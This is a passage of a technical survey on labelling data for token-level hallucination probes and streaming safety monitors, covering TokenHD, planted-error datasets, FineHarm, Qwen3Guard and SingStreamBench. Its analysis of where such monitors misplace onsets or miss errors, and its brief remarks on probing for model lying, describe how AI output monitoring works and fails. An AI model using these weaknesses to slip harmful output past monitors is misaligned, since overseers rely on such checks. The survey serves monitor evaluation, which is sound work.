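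For the last audit, Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 of the test responses. The Llama-3.1-8B probe's AUC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 when measured against the new labels, and the Llama-3.3-70B probe's rose from 0.933 to 0.941. If the probes had mainly learned the quirks of Sonnet 4's labelling, their scores should have fallen. But similar AUCs don't show that the two annotators gave the same labels, and this comparison can't detect mistakes that both make.

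Both annotators come from Anthropic, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are more alike when the models share a developer, and also when each model is more accurate. Choosing an annotator from another company may therefore help less than hoped.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence as

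n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For these three, that gives 3/2.12, or about 1.4. Combining strong models with weaker open ones produced more independent evidence than combining the strong models alone. Fact-checking with web search is a different task that uses evidence from outside the model, but two annotators that find the same misleading page will still make the same mistake.

### Marking errors in a chain of reasoning

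Web search is little help in finding the wrong line of a calculation. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a pipeline called TokenHD to label such errors. They used it to train Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to score every token of a solution written by another model. The same labels could train a probe on the writing model's hidden states, which these detectors don't use.

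Four language models, the "critics", read each solution and copy out every passage that contains an error. On average, 64% of their quotations match the solution exactly, from 27% for DeepSeek's R1-Qwen3-8B to 96% for GPT-4.1. Most mismatches are differences in formula formatting or paragraph breaks. Discarding every mismatch, as Obeso and colleagues do, would remove nearly three quarters of R1-Qwen3-8B's quotations. Min and colleagues instead ask o4-mini to find the original wording, in up to three rounds, which raises the share of matched quotations to 98%. The check confirms that the restored wording occurs somewhere in the solution, but not that it is the passage the critic meant.

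TokenHD then converts the matched passages into token labels, marking a token as positive if any part of it overlaps one of them. Models divide text into tokens differently, so the same mark can produce different labels for different models. If a critic marks only the last two digits of "2002", the whole year is labeled positive for a model that treats it as one token, but only the second half is for a model that splits it into "20" and "02". Itkin's rule for words, which requires more than half of the characters to fall inside the mark, would leave "2002" unmarked.

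Each critic reads a solution several times, and its score for a token is the share of readings in which it marked that token. TokenHD takes a weighted sum of the critics' scores, with weights fitted to reference labels on a small validation set. The weights are about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and almost zero for R1-Qwen3-8B. For example, if each critic reads a solution three times, and o4-mini marks a token twice, GPT-4.1 marks it every time and the other two never do, the label is 0.60 × 2/3 + 0.30 × 1, or 0.70. The detector trains directly on these soft labels, using cross-entropy with extra weight on the error term because errors are rare.

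Min and colleagues drop flawed solutions from the training data if no token's combined score reaches 0.5. With these weights, the other three critics can reach only about 0.40 together, so a flawed solution is dropped whenever o4-mini finds no error in it. They also drop solutions with a wrong final answer in which no critic found an error. Both filters remove unreliable labels, but they also remove many of the errors that are hardest to see.

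The weighting clearly brings the labels closer to the reference. With all four critics, a plain average scores an F1 of 60.2% and the weighted version 78.2%. With only GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, the weighted version scores 78.8%, so adding the two weaker critics doesn't raise the F1. However, detectors trained on the weighted labels did better than detectors trained on o4-mini's marks alone, which suggests that a second critic still helps.

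### Agreement with GPT-5 and o3

For the test labels, Min and colleagues average the marks of two stronger models, GPT-5 and o3, and count a token as an error if the average is above 0.5. The table gives token-level F1, in percent, on solutions that contain at least one marked error. All the solutions are GPT-4o-mini's answers to mathematics problems.

| Model | Role | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
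|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | test labeller | 86.7 | 84.0 | 87.9 | 84.9 |
| o3 | test labeller | 82.0 | 80.4 | 85.9 | 79.4 |
| o4-mini | critic | 71.4 | 67.7 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
| QwQ-32B | critic | 55.1 | 50.6 | 56.2 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | critic | 46.6 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 49.8 |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | critic | 44.0 | 34.5 | 40.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | before training | 49.5 | 47.0 | 48.9 | 46.0 |
| TokenHD, 0.6B | detector | 63.6 | 61.4 | 64.3 | 65.0 |
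| TokenHD, 8B | detector | 64.6 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 68.5 |

The detectors, which write out no reasoning, do better than three of the four critics whose marks they learned from. The exception is o4-mini, which supplied about 60% of every training label and outperforms the detectors on all four tests. The 0.6B detector is nearly as good as the 8B one at finding errors, but on correct solutions it wrongly flags 5% to 11% of the tokens, compared with 1% to 4% for the 8B detector.

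The order changes under AUC, with the 8B detector ahead of o4-mini on all four tests (0.89 against 0.85 on MATH-500). Part of this lead comes from the scoring, because the detector gives graded scores while each critic's marks count only as 0 or 1 in this comparison. Averaging repeated readings, as the training pipeline does, would have given the critics graded scores too.

All of these figures measure agreement with GPT-5 and o3. The two labellers' own scores compare each model with an average that includes its own marks, so they don't show how often either model is right. If each labeller marks a solution once, a token counts as an error only when both mark it, because a single mark gives an average of exactly 0.5, which isn't enough. An error that only GPT-5 noticed would then count as correct text, and a detector's finding it would count as a false alarm.

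Min and colleagues address this concern by having people rate a sample of the marks from 1 to 5. For mathematics and science, the ratings averaged 4.69 for accuracy and 4.57 for completeness (4.63 overall). For code, they averaged 4.40 for accuracy and 4.69 for completeness (4.55 overall).

These ratings are encouraging, but the raters, like the people who corrected HalluEntity's labels, didn't mark the text independently. Judging completeness also requires finding errors that were left unmarked. The raters had help from Gemini 3.1 Pro, although they made the final decisions. A mean rating of 4.57 can't be converted into a share of errors found.

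In reasoning, it can also be unclear which tokens to mark. Suppose a solution contains 6 × 7 = 41 and then adds 10 to get 51. The multiplication is wrong, so the final result is wrong too, even though the addition is correct. One rule in the raters' guidelines is to mark both an error and a later error that it causes. Another is to mark the later step only if it adds an independent error. Labellers who read these rules differently could disagree about everything after the first mistake, which can be most of a long solution.

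The scores also depend heavily on which model wrote the solutions. On MATH-500, the 8B detector's F1 falls from 64.6 to 41.4 when the solutions come from Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of GPT-4o-mini. Adding Gemini's solutions and some programming tasks to the training data raises F1 only to 42.5, so unfamiliar text isn't the main problem. Gemini's mistakes may be harder to locate, or the labellers may mark them less consistently. The broader training data helps more on programming problems, raising F1 from 49.4 to 73.6 on one test of GPT-4o-mini's code.

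### When models supply both the training labels and the test

If the same annotator labels the training and test data, a probe can score well by learning the annotator's mistakes. Suppose an annotator can rarely confirm page numbers in citations and so flags most of them, including correct ones. A probe that learns to flag page numbers will score higher than one that can tell correct page numbers from false ones. More training data from this annotator won't fix the problem, because the new labels will contain the same mistakes.

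Obeso and colleagues' main results carry this risk, since Sonnet 4 labelled both the training and test data. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, used the same released annotations to train and test probes on hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B. On LongFact, a linear probe reached an AUC of 0.902 and a small neural network 0.953. The network may be better at recognizing false details or better at predicting what Sonnet 4 would flag, and a test on Sonnet 4's labels can't show which. The paper's results also call for some caution, because its accuracy column repeats the AUC to four decimals in every row, which looks like a copying error.

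Min and colleagues use different models for training and testing, and argue that this prevents the detector from copying the test labellers. The separation is only partial, because the labellers GPT-5 and o3, the dominant critic o4-mini and the solution writer GPT-4o-mini all come from OpenAI. The critics' weights were also fitted to reference labels from the labeller models, so some of o4-mini's high weight may reflect its similarity to the labellers. For programming tasks, Min and colleagues replaced o3 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes the test labels less dependent on one company.

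*Preference Leakage* (2025) documents a related bias in which models acting as judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a close relative. A detector trained on one model's labels could gain a similar advantage when a related model labels the test data, although the paper studied judgements of whole responses rather than spans.

An annotator can also be related to the model whose text it marks. For *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B marked unsupported passages in responses from three models that RAGTruth doesn't cover, two of which were smaller Qwen2.5 models. If models in this family share a blind spot, the annotator could miss the errors that the smaller models make, though having the source documents to check against should help. After an audit of 90 responses and 220 marked spans, the paper concludes that the labels are accurate enough to train on. Test labels need to be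 more accurate, because a probe can average out scattered mistakes over many training examples, while mistakes in a test set directly affect the score.

Tests with known answers avoid this circularity. Obeso and colleagues also tested their probes on TriviaQA, a set of short quiz questions, and on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that they kept out of training. In both tests, a language model compares the answers with an answer key and doesn't have to decide what is true. The LoRA probes for the two models reached AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98 on TriviaQA and 0.88 each on MATH, so they can't merely be imitating Sonnet 4.

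The linear probes' advantage is less consistent on these tests. On the 70B model, they beat every uncertainty measure. On the 8B model, plain entropy was slightly better on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92), as was semantic entropy on MATH (0.85 against 0.845). Short answers may suit the uncertainty measures better, so these results don't prove that Sonnet 4's labels inflated the probes' scores on long text. The tests also provide little evidence about whether the probes flag the right tokens. TriviaQA scores only the answer itself, and only for questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. MATH scores a whole solution by its highest-scoring token.

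Min and colleagues sampled ten new solutions to each MATH-500 problem that GPT-4o-mini had first got wrong, and used the 8B detector to choose one. The chosen solution was correct 35.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote, and at least one of the ten was correct for 56.4% of the problems. But the best selection rule was to take the solution with the smallest minimum token score. That rule ignores the tokens that the detector scores as most likely to be wrong, so its success isn't evidence that the detector locates errors correctly.

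A test of self-correction comes closer. GPT-4o-mini retried problems it had got wrong and solved them within three attempts 16.9% of the time without hints, and 19.9% of the time when the detector had highlighted suspect passages. Highlighting whole paragraphs gave 19.1%, so most of the improvement came from showing the rough location of the error. Highlighting the passages marked by GPT-5 and o3 gave 20.3%, so this test can barely distinguish a good detector from a perfect one.

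## Errors planted at known positions

An experimenter who inserts an error into a text knows where it is without asking an annotator. The experimenter starts with text they believe is correct, such as an encyclopedia article. They, or a language model following instructions, change some words and record their positions. The probed model then processes the altered text as if it were its own output, which researchers call forced decoding.

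If we change the year in "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" to 1871, we label the year positive and every other word negative. These labels are correct only if the change made the sentence false and the source had no errors. Replacing "1867" with "the 1860s" would leave the sentence true, and any error already in the source would be labeled as correct text.

### Three ways of planting errors

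In *Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation*, Zhou, Neubig and colleagues (2020) planted errors to train detectors of hallucinated words in machine translations and news summaries. They removed a random share of the words from a correct sentence, up to 60% for translations and 40% for summaries. BART, a model trained to repair damaged text, then filled the gaps without seeing the source document. Every word that differed from the original was labeled "hallucinated", so even a correct synonym counted as an error.

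On six sets of real machine output that people had marked, these detectors reached a token F1 of 0.42 to 0.66. On translations, they scored far higher than the simple rules Zhou and colleagues compared them with. On summaries, rules that looked for each word or a synonym in the article came within about 0.04 of the detectors' F1. The detectors flagged 49% to 58% of the words in the summaries, while people had marked 38% to 53%. The training labels may be part of the reason, because they treat harmless rewording as an error.

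*A Token-level Reference-free Hallucination Detection Benchmark for Free-form Text Generation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduces HaDes, a dataset in which the language model BERT replaced words and names in Wikipedia passages and four to six people compared each replacement with the original. In the early rounds, these judges counted about 90% of the replacements as hallucinations and the rest as harmless. Liu and colleagues then selected cases for a more even mix and dropped the 14% on which the judges reached no consensus. That left 10,954 examples, 54.5% of them hallucinations.

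Seeing the original made the judging much easier. Annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87. This measure of agreement corrects for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect. In a pilot study on text that GPT-3 had written, where no original existed, annotators had trouble agreeing at all.

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert six kinds of error, one at a time, into 35,074 passages based mostly on Wikipedia. Some of these errors would not make a statement false, such as a subjective remark wishing that a novel had more exciting plot twists. People rated 50 of the passages from 0 to 2, giving a 2 only if every inserted error met the criterion. The mean was 1.66 for following the error definitions and 1.36 for realism. The realism mean implies that at least about a third of the passages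 scored below 2, so unrealistic errors were common even in this fairly careful pipeline.

The resulting detector, FAVA, still worked on natural errors. It looks up Wikipedia passages and reads the text itself, not the writing model's hidden states. It scored an F1 of about 80% at detecting whether a sentence contained an error, on responses from both ChatGPT and Llama-2-70B. ChatGPT with the same kind of lookup scored 65% and 73%, respectively. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) continued the approach in *HAD*, using about 90,000 synthetic samples to train detectors that mark spans.

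### Planted errors as training for natural ones

In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) tested what probes on Llama-2-13B lose by training on planted errors instead of natural ones, which FAVA's results don't show. The model summarized news articles, continued conversations using a supplied fact, and described restaurants from a list of attributes. Three annotators marked the smallest unsupported spans in each response.

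For the planted news errors, the researchers used an existing set of hand-edited summaries. For the other two tasks, they left a human-written response alone and changed the fact or attributes it was based on, so that the response no longer matched. The table gives F1 for deciding whether a whole response contains a hallucination. The last column gives the F1 of random guessing on the natural responses, with the guessing rate chosen to maximize F1.

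| Task | Natural to natural | Planted to natural | Planted to planted | Natural to planted | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| Conversation | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Restaurants | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.71 |

*Column headings give the training data first and the test data second.*

Probes trained and tested on planted errors reach an F1 of up to 0.99. On natural errors, probes with the same training do barely better than guessing for conversations and no better than guessing for restaurants. Testing only on planted errors would have badly overestimated how well these probes detect natural ones.

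The F1 of 0.17 for news is harder to interpret. Half of the planted news summaries contain an error, so flagging every summary would give an F1 of 0.67. The probe must have flagged very few of the summaries with errors, perhaps only because its threshold didn't suit human-written text. The edited summaries also came from another project with different annotation instructions, and there were fewer of them to train on. All these scores are for whole responses, so they don't show how well a probe trained on planted errors can find the wrong token.

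Newer studies disagree about how well planted errors substitute for natural ones. The two most relevant studies test models that read the finished text, not probes. *DetailVerifyBench* (2026) tests how well models locate errors in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a token F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on natural ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. F1 falls when errors are rarer, so a difference in error rates could explain some of this gap. The paper concludes that planted errors can still show which model is better, and these two models rank in the same order on both tests.

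*HalluPeer* (2026) offers evidence that training on planted errors can transfer to genuine ones. A detector trained only on errors planted in peer reviews for one machine learning conference found all 20 genuine errors among 1,161 reviews for another, with a false positive rate of 22.1%. With only 20 errors, the 95% Wilson interval for recall has a lower bound of about 84%. The false positive rate implies about 250 false alarms, so only about 7% of the flagged reviews would contain a genuine error. The genuine errors were also reviewers' mistakes, which may not resemble a language model's.

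One problem is that people and programs plant errors in a different mix from the one that occurs naturally. Mishra and colleagues inserted six kinds of error in similar numbers, so wrong relations, such as "acquired" for "was acquired by", make up 20% of the planted errors. In the natural responses they annotated, wrong relations made up between 2% and 5% of errors. *UHGEval* (2023) criticizes the random replacements in HaDes on similar grounds. Some natural failures can't be produced by changing a few words. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) describes an earlier classification of translation errors that includes outputs detached from the source sentence.

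### Words the model did not choose

The main objection to planted errors is that the probed model didn't generate them, and a better mix of errors would not change that. Suppose that, after "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in", a model gives "1867" a probability of 95% and "1871" a probability of 1%. If we plant "1871", the model processes a word that conflicts with its own prediction. A model that writes "1871" on its own might have given it 40%, because it never learned the date well. A probe trained on planted years could learn to detect the conflict and miss natural errors like this one, where there is little conflict.

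Text that a model wrote itself is called on-policy, and text from anywhere else is off-policy. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) presents evidence that models trained beyond next-word prediction, as chat assistants are, recognize their own text and internally represent how surprising their input is. It also reports that, in several model families, these models' uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, is three to four times lower for on-policy text than for off-policy text. A probe could therefore pick up a signal of off-policy text instead of a signal of error.

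But probes seem to work almost as well on text from another model. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on Mistral-Small-24B with either its own responses or those of Llama-3.1-8B, and the AUCs differed by no more than 0.02. CH-Wang and colleagues had the 7B and 70B Llama-2 models read the 13B model's responses, and found no significant difference in how well probes detected hallucinations. *Grounding Probes* also detects hallucinations with models that only read the responses, but doesn't measure what a probe on the writing model would add.

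These results are consistent with the objection. In a response by another model, the correct words are as foreign as the wrong ones, so foreignness doesn't help a probe tell them apart. But a planted error is foreign to the passage around it, so surprise coincides with the positive label. The same problem arises whenever the two classes differ in who wrote them, for example if the positive examples come from edited text and the negative ones from the model's own responses.

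An experimenter can reduce this problem by also planting harmless changes and labelling them negative. In HaDes, both positive and negative labels fall on words that BERT inserted, so a detector that only recognized replaced words would score no better than chance. The inserted words should also be about equally surprising in both classes, since false replacements may otherwise be more surprising.

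For two of their tasks, CH-Wang and colleagues planted errors by changing the source document, so the response contained no edited words. Probes trained on natural errors did well on the planted errors in those two tasks (0.90 and 0.94, against 0.17 for edited summaries). This fits the objection, though the news task also differed in other ways.

Besides surprise, a probe can use the wording itself as a shortcut. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined four datasets that supply a correct and a false answer to each question. A score based only on the answers' words, without access to a model, reached AUCs of 0.69 to 0.98. The same score was at chance on two datasets of freely written responses. Testing on errors inserted by a different model partly checks for such shortcuts. The detectors in *HalluPeer*, trained on errors inserted by Qwen3-32B, changed by at most 0.02 in token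 F1 when Mistral or Llama models inserted the errors. But all three followed the same instructions, so the detectors could still have learned a pattern that those instructions produce.

Even with such controls, planted errors are not useful for studying deceptive intent. An intention to deceive, if a model has one, would have to accompany the model's own choice of a false word, but here the experimenter chooses the word. The blog post *Try training token-level probes* acknowledges this limit for its probe, which was trained on true and false answers written by Claude and read by a small Qwen model. The post recommends on-policy text for detecting lying.

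A middle option is to arrange conditions that provoke a model into making errors. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes these errors from both natural and constructed ones. Obeso and colleagues come close to this when they ask for as many names and dates as possible. The model then chooses the wrong words itself, but someone still has to find them.

### Measuring what an annotator misses

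Planted errors are most useful for testing the annotators. To calculate recall, we need to know how many errors the text contains. In natural text, we have to check every claim to find out, and the checker can miss some too. When we plant the errors, we know the number from the start. This is how Obeso and colleagues could tell that their pipeline had missed about a fifth of 904 insertions. *On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) also argues that developers often have too few natural hallucinations to work with, and can use planted ones the way software developers use artificial test cases.

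Precision is harder to measure with planted errors, because a flag on unchanged text may mark a real mistake. We can correct recall on planted errors for an unrealistic mix of error types. Suppose an annotator catches 90% of planted wrong names and 50% of planted wrong relations. If we planted equal numbers of each, its overall recall is 70%. If 95% of natural errors are wrong names and 5% are wrong relations, the better estimate is 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 50%, or 88%. This correction doesn't help if planted wrong names are easier to spot than natural ones, and results from *DetailVerifyBench* suggest the difference can be large. Without evidence that planted and natural errors are equally hard to spot, it is safer to treat recall on planted errors as optimistic.

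### When only later words reveal the error

Labeling the exact word that was changed can put the label before the point where any probe could detect the error. In an example adapted from *Try training token-level probes*, changing "four" to "two" in "The human heart has four chambers" makes the sentence false, and the label goes on "two". But "The human heart has two" could still continue with "atria" and be true, so the sentence becomes false only at "chambers".

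A probe that sees only the prefix can't distinguish these sentences at "two", so it can only learn how often each label occurs, as with copied response labels. A probe that correctly reacts at "chambers" gets a miss on "two" and a false alarm on "chambers". Labelling "two chambers" as one span and using its highest token score avoids this, as does moving the label to the word that makes the sentence false.

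The probe might have more information in on-policy text, because a model that is about to write "chambers" may already represent that word when it writes "two". This plan is absent when the "two" is planted.

Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on HaDes, once with the text on both sides of the replaced word and once with only the text up to and including it. Without the later text, accuracy fell from 72–73% to 70–71%.

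## Finding the point where a response becomes unsafe

Harm is often harder to locate than a factual error such as a wrong date, which can be fixed by replacing a few tokens. Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his ex-wife's routine, and it answers "She leaves the office at six and walks home alone through the park". Each word is ordinary, but the sentence is dangerous because of who is asking and because it combines a time, a route and the word "alone". Someone highlighting the harmful tokens could reasonably mark the time, the park or the whole sentence. Because risk usually shows across a phrase or a passage, *PGuard* (2026), a guardrail for models that handle images as well as text, can score a sample of the tokens instead of all of them.

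Many datasets therefore record only an onset, the first point at which the text so far counts as unsafe. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a safety classifier for responses in many languages, spells out the rule. If o is the onset token, the label of token t is

y(t) = 0 if the response is safe or t < o

y(t) = 1 if the response is unsafe and t ≥ o

The dataset stores the onset as a character position, and a token that straddles this position counts as unsafe. Contested responses get no labels, and neither do unsafe responses whose harmful part was cut off.

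Training gives tokens within 16 places of the onset five times the normal weight in the first phase and three times in the second. In a 200-token response with its onset at token 61, this window holds 33 tokens, which carry about half of the total weight in the first phase. The weighting concentrates training on the moment when the classifier should react. It also magnifies the effect of small errors in placing the onset, because the mislabeled tokens all lie inside the window.

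Under this rule, once a response becomes unsafe, the rest of it counts as unsafe too. One response in Li and colleagues' FineHarm dataset contains four sorted numbers, a poem about the ocean, an explanation of how to break into someone's email and, at the end, an omelette recipe. Onset labels mark the recipe as unsafe. That doesn't matter if the system stops a response when it becomes unsafe, since it would never reach the recipe.

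*C-SafeGen* (2026) explicitly assumes a similar rule for claims instead of tokens. Under this rule, a risky claim early in an output makes the whole output risky. The paper calls this a conservative simplification. The assumption fails when later text removes the risk, for example when a response quotes a scam email in full and then explains how to recognize it.

### Marking the content words of harmful sentences

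FineHarm labels individual words. Li and colleagues started with 43,628 responses that each had a single label. Most came from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B generated the rest, and three moderation tools labeled those by majority vote. A language model then split each response into sentences and labeled each sentence harmful or harmless. Software that identifies parts of speech picked out the nouns, verbs, adjectives and other content words in the harmful sentences, and Li and colleagues labeled those words harmful. The finished dataset has 29,082 prompt-response pairs.

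In the sentence about the ex-wife, "leaves", "office" and "walks" would be labeled harmful, while "she", "the" and "through" would be labeled harmless. The labels would keep switching, although the danger doesn't change from word to word. A probe trained on them would partly learn to recognize parts of speech.

Li and colleagues also tried three other ways of labelling. The first copied the response label to every token. The second marked tokens to which an uncensored model and a safety-trained model gave very different probabilities. For the third, they had GPT-4o-mini delete as few words as possible to make a response harmless, then marked the deleted words. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter monitor on each set of labels and measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses.

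| Labelling method | Macro F1 on whole responses |
|---|---|
| Content words of harmful sentences | 97.9 |
| Response label copied to every token | 95.4 |
| Words deleted by GPT-4o-mini | 92.8 |
| Difference between two models' probabilities | 89.9 |

Copying does not involve locating the harm, yet it beat two methods designed to do so. A ranking based on whole responses is therefore weak evidence that the top method labels the right words. Li and colleagues also checked the labels by hand and found the three alternatives unreliable.

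The *SingProbe Technical Report*, from Ant Group, later described "substantial noise" in FineHarm's word labels after a manual inspection. The dataset's counts suggest a possible source. Li and colleagues kept a benign response only if the labelling model had marked none of its sentences as harmful, and the number of benign responses fell from 29,564 to 16,245. If this filter explains the whole drop, the model marked at least one sentence as harmful in 45% of the responses labelled benign.

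The remaining benign responses average about ten sentences, so wrongly marking only 6% of sentences would be enough to produce such a drop. Some of the marks may have been right and the response labels wrong, but the model was prompted to mark sentences that are "harmful or sensitive", which encourages over-marking. The filter removes these mistakes only from benign responses. A harmful response passes if it has at least one marked sentence, even if the model also marked harmless ones.

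### The monitor trained on FineHarm

The Streaming Content Monitor, or SCM, is a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters that reads the text itself, not the writing model's hidden states. It scores each token as it arrives. During training it also scores the complete response from the last token, and one term of the penalty links the two scores:

−log(1 − c + c·m)

Here c is the score for the whole response and m is the highest token score. If c is 0.9 and m is only 0.2, the term is 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the term falls to 0.09. Training therefore pushes the monitor to give at least one token a high score whenever the whole response looks harmful. Like the span-max term that Obeso and colleagues use, the term does not depend on which token gets the high score.

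SCM stops a response once a set number of tokens, four in the main tests, have scored above a threshold. The 7B version reached a macro F1 of 97.5. An ordinary classifier of the same size, trained on complete responses, scored 92.8 on them but only 78.6 when run on responses as they were being generated, because it wrongly stopped 37% of the benign ones.

Li and colleagues report that SCM stops harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average. This average doesn't account for where the harm began, so it doesn't show whether SCM stopped promptly or too early. The paper's accuracy scores are all for whole responses, so they don't test the word labels. In one example, SCM reacts to the "However" between a warning that poaching is illegal and a guide to poaching. "However" is harmless under FineHarm's rule, so a monitor that reacts to it is predicting what comes next.

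### Sampled continuations and a judge

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* sets out a way to find an onset automatically in a response that already has a label of "unsafe" or "controversial". For each token i, several language models continue the prefix that ends there, producing k continuations (rollouts) in all. Qwen3Guard-Gen, a classifier for complete responses, then judges each completed text, including the prefix:

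rollout(i) = 1 if at least 85% of the k completed texts are unsafe or controversial, otherwise 0

The threshold of 85% matched human annotations well in pilot experiments. To keep the rollout test from placing the onset too early, a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to predict what follows:

judge(i) = 1 if the prefix is already unsafe, otherwise 0

The onset is the first token for which both tests give 1. That token and every later one take the response's label, and all earlier tokens count as safe.

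Suppose someone asks a model how to get into a neighbour's house, and it writes a 200-token response. The response first explains how locks work, and at token 40 it has just written "Without a key, you can still get in as follows:". Nine of ten continuations give usable instructions, so the rollout test returns 1. The judge rates the prefix safe because it contains only a description of locks and an announcement. At token 55, the response has given its first usable step. All ten completed texts are unsafe and the judge rates the prefix unsafe, so token 55 is the onset. Tokens 1 to 54 are labelled safe and tokens 55 to 200 unsafe. A forecast label would have turned positive by token 40.

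The two tests overlap more than this example suggests. Every completed text contains the prefix, so once the prefix is harmful, nearly all the completed texts are too. If both classifiers applied the same standard and made no mistakes, the judge could determine the onset without the rollouts.

Rollouts also serve as a check on the judge's labels. A judge might label a prefix ending in "the easiest way to poison a dog" unsafe, but if most continuations turn out to be warnings about leaving chocolate within reach, the prefix doesn't get the unsafe label. Although the test samples continuations, the resulting labels still describe only the text so far. A probe that correctly foresees harm at token 40 would therefore get 15 false alarms, one for each token it flags before the unsafe label begins.

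Sampling also adds noise. With ten continuations, the 85% threshold requires at least nine to be unsafe. If the true share of unsafe continuations at some token is 80%, nine or more will be unsafe 38% of the time. The search takes the first token that passes, so it tends to place the onset too early when the true share stays just below the threshold for several tokens. If the share is 80% at three tokens and the judge already labels the prefix unsafe at each, the chance that at least one passes is 76%, assuming independent samples.

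More continuations would reduce this noise, but ten for each token of a 200-token response already means 2,000 texts to write and check. The Sing Team gives this workload as a reason to train on response labels instead.

### Testing the onset against people

Qwen3Guard-Stream, the token-by-token classifier trained on these labels, is a separate Qwen3 model that reads the text as it appears. To test whether it reacts at the right moment, the Qwen3Guard team asked people to mark the earliest sentence in which a response becomes unsafe or controversial. The team chose sentences because it expected people to agree poorly on tokens. After dropping samples with inconsistent annotations, the team had 813 samples with only a final response and 569 that also included the responding model's reasoning. A flag counts only if the classifier labels two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, which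 prevents a single stray score from stopping a response.

In 86.0% of the samples without reasoning, the first token the classifier flagged fell inside the sentence people had chosen. For samples with reasoning, the team reports a looser measure, and the classifier detected unsafe content within 128 tokens in 66.8% of them. The count presumably starts at the chosen sentence, since the team presents this as a measure of delay. At 25 tokens per sentence, 128 tokens is about five sentences, so the classifier's timing on reasoning is much worse than the two percentages suggest. The team attributes the difficulty to the informal, unstructured way models write when they reason.

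Dropping the samples that annotators disagreed on probably raises both figures. Annotators are most likely to disagree when a response moves gradually from general information to harmful detail, and a classifier is likely to make more errors on the same responses. The size of the effect depends on how many samples were dropped.

Suppose the 813 came from an original 1,000. The classifier picked the right sentence in about 699 of them. If careful discussion settled the other 187 and the classifier was right on half, its overall accuracy would be 79%. It would be 70% if the classifier got all 187 wrong and 89% if it got them all right.

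Some of the dropped responses may have no single correct onset, so it would be unfair to mark a classifier wrong on them. But dropping them means the score applies only to responses with a clear onset, and a user can't know in advance which those are. One remedy is to keep every response and report two rates, one for responses where the annotators agreed and one for the rest. In the second group, a flag would count as correct if it falls in any sentence an annotator chose.

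The 86.0% also needs a baseline. The Sing Team notes that most unsafe responses in existing datasets turn harmful near the start, and the Qwen3Guard test draws partly on public datasets of this kind. If 70% of the samples became unsafe in their first sentence, a rule that flagged the first sentence of every response, whatever it said, would score 70%.

The harmful words in FineHarm are spread fairly evenly over the responses, which can be consistent with an early onset. A response that turns harmful in its first sentence and continues in the same way has harmful words throughout.

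### Judging a response one sentence at a time

The Sing Team designed SingStreamBench to include responses that start safely. The team took questions and responses from existing safety datasets and kept only those whose labels three language models all confirmed. One of the three, chosen at random for each task, then wrote the additions that make up most of the benchmark's six tiers.

| Tier | Question | Response | What it tests |
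|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | original | original | ordinary performance |
| 1 | unsafe | safe refusal | whether the question alone sets off an alarm |
| 2 | original | safe opening, then a safe continuation | whether a safe opening sets off an alarm |
| 3 | original | background or a disclaimer, then the unsafe response | whether a safe opening delays detection |
| 4 | original, with background text in front | original unsafe response | whether a long question causes confusion |
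| 5 | one unsafe question among safe ones | safe text, then the unsafe response | long questions and safe openings together |

To find the onset, the team splits a response into sentences and has Kimi-K2.6, one of the three models, judge the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. The onset is the start of the sentence whose addition first produces an unsafe verdict. For a safe response, every prefix has to pass. People checked the 210 samples in the core benchmark, and a larger version has 2,428.

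The second tier is especially useful because it pairs samples that share an opening. A model takes the safe opening of another sample and continues it harmlessly. If the original turned unsafe, the same opening appears once before harmful text and once before harmless text. Onset labels mark the opening safe both times, whereas copying the response's label to every token would mark it unsafe in the original. With onset labels, a probe that reacts to the topic or to an ominous opening therefore gets false alarms in both versions.

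Placing the onset at the start of a sentence labels some tokens unsafe too early. If a 25-token sentence contains nothing harmful until its last five tokens, the first 20 are still labelled unsafe. A probe that reacts exactly when the text becomes unsafe is counted as missing all 20. Qwen3Guard's method would label those 20 tokens safe, so a classifier trained on its labels may lose some accuracy on SingStreamBench just because the two conventions differ.

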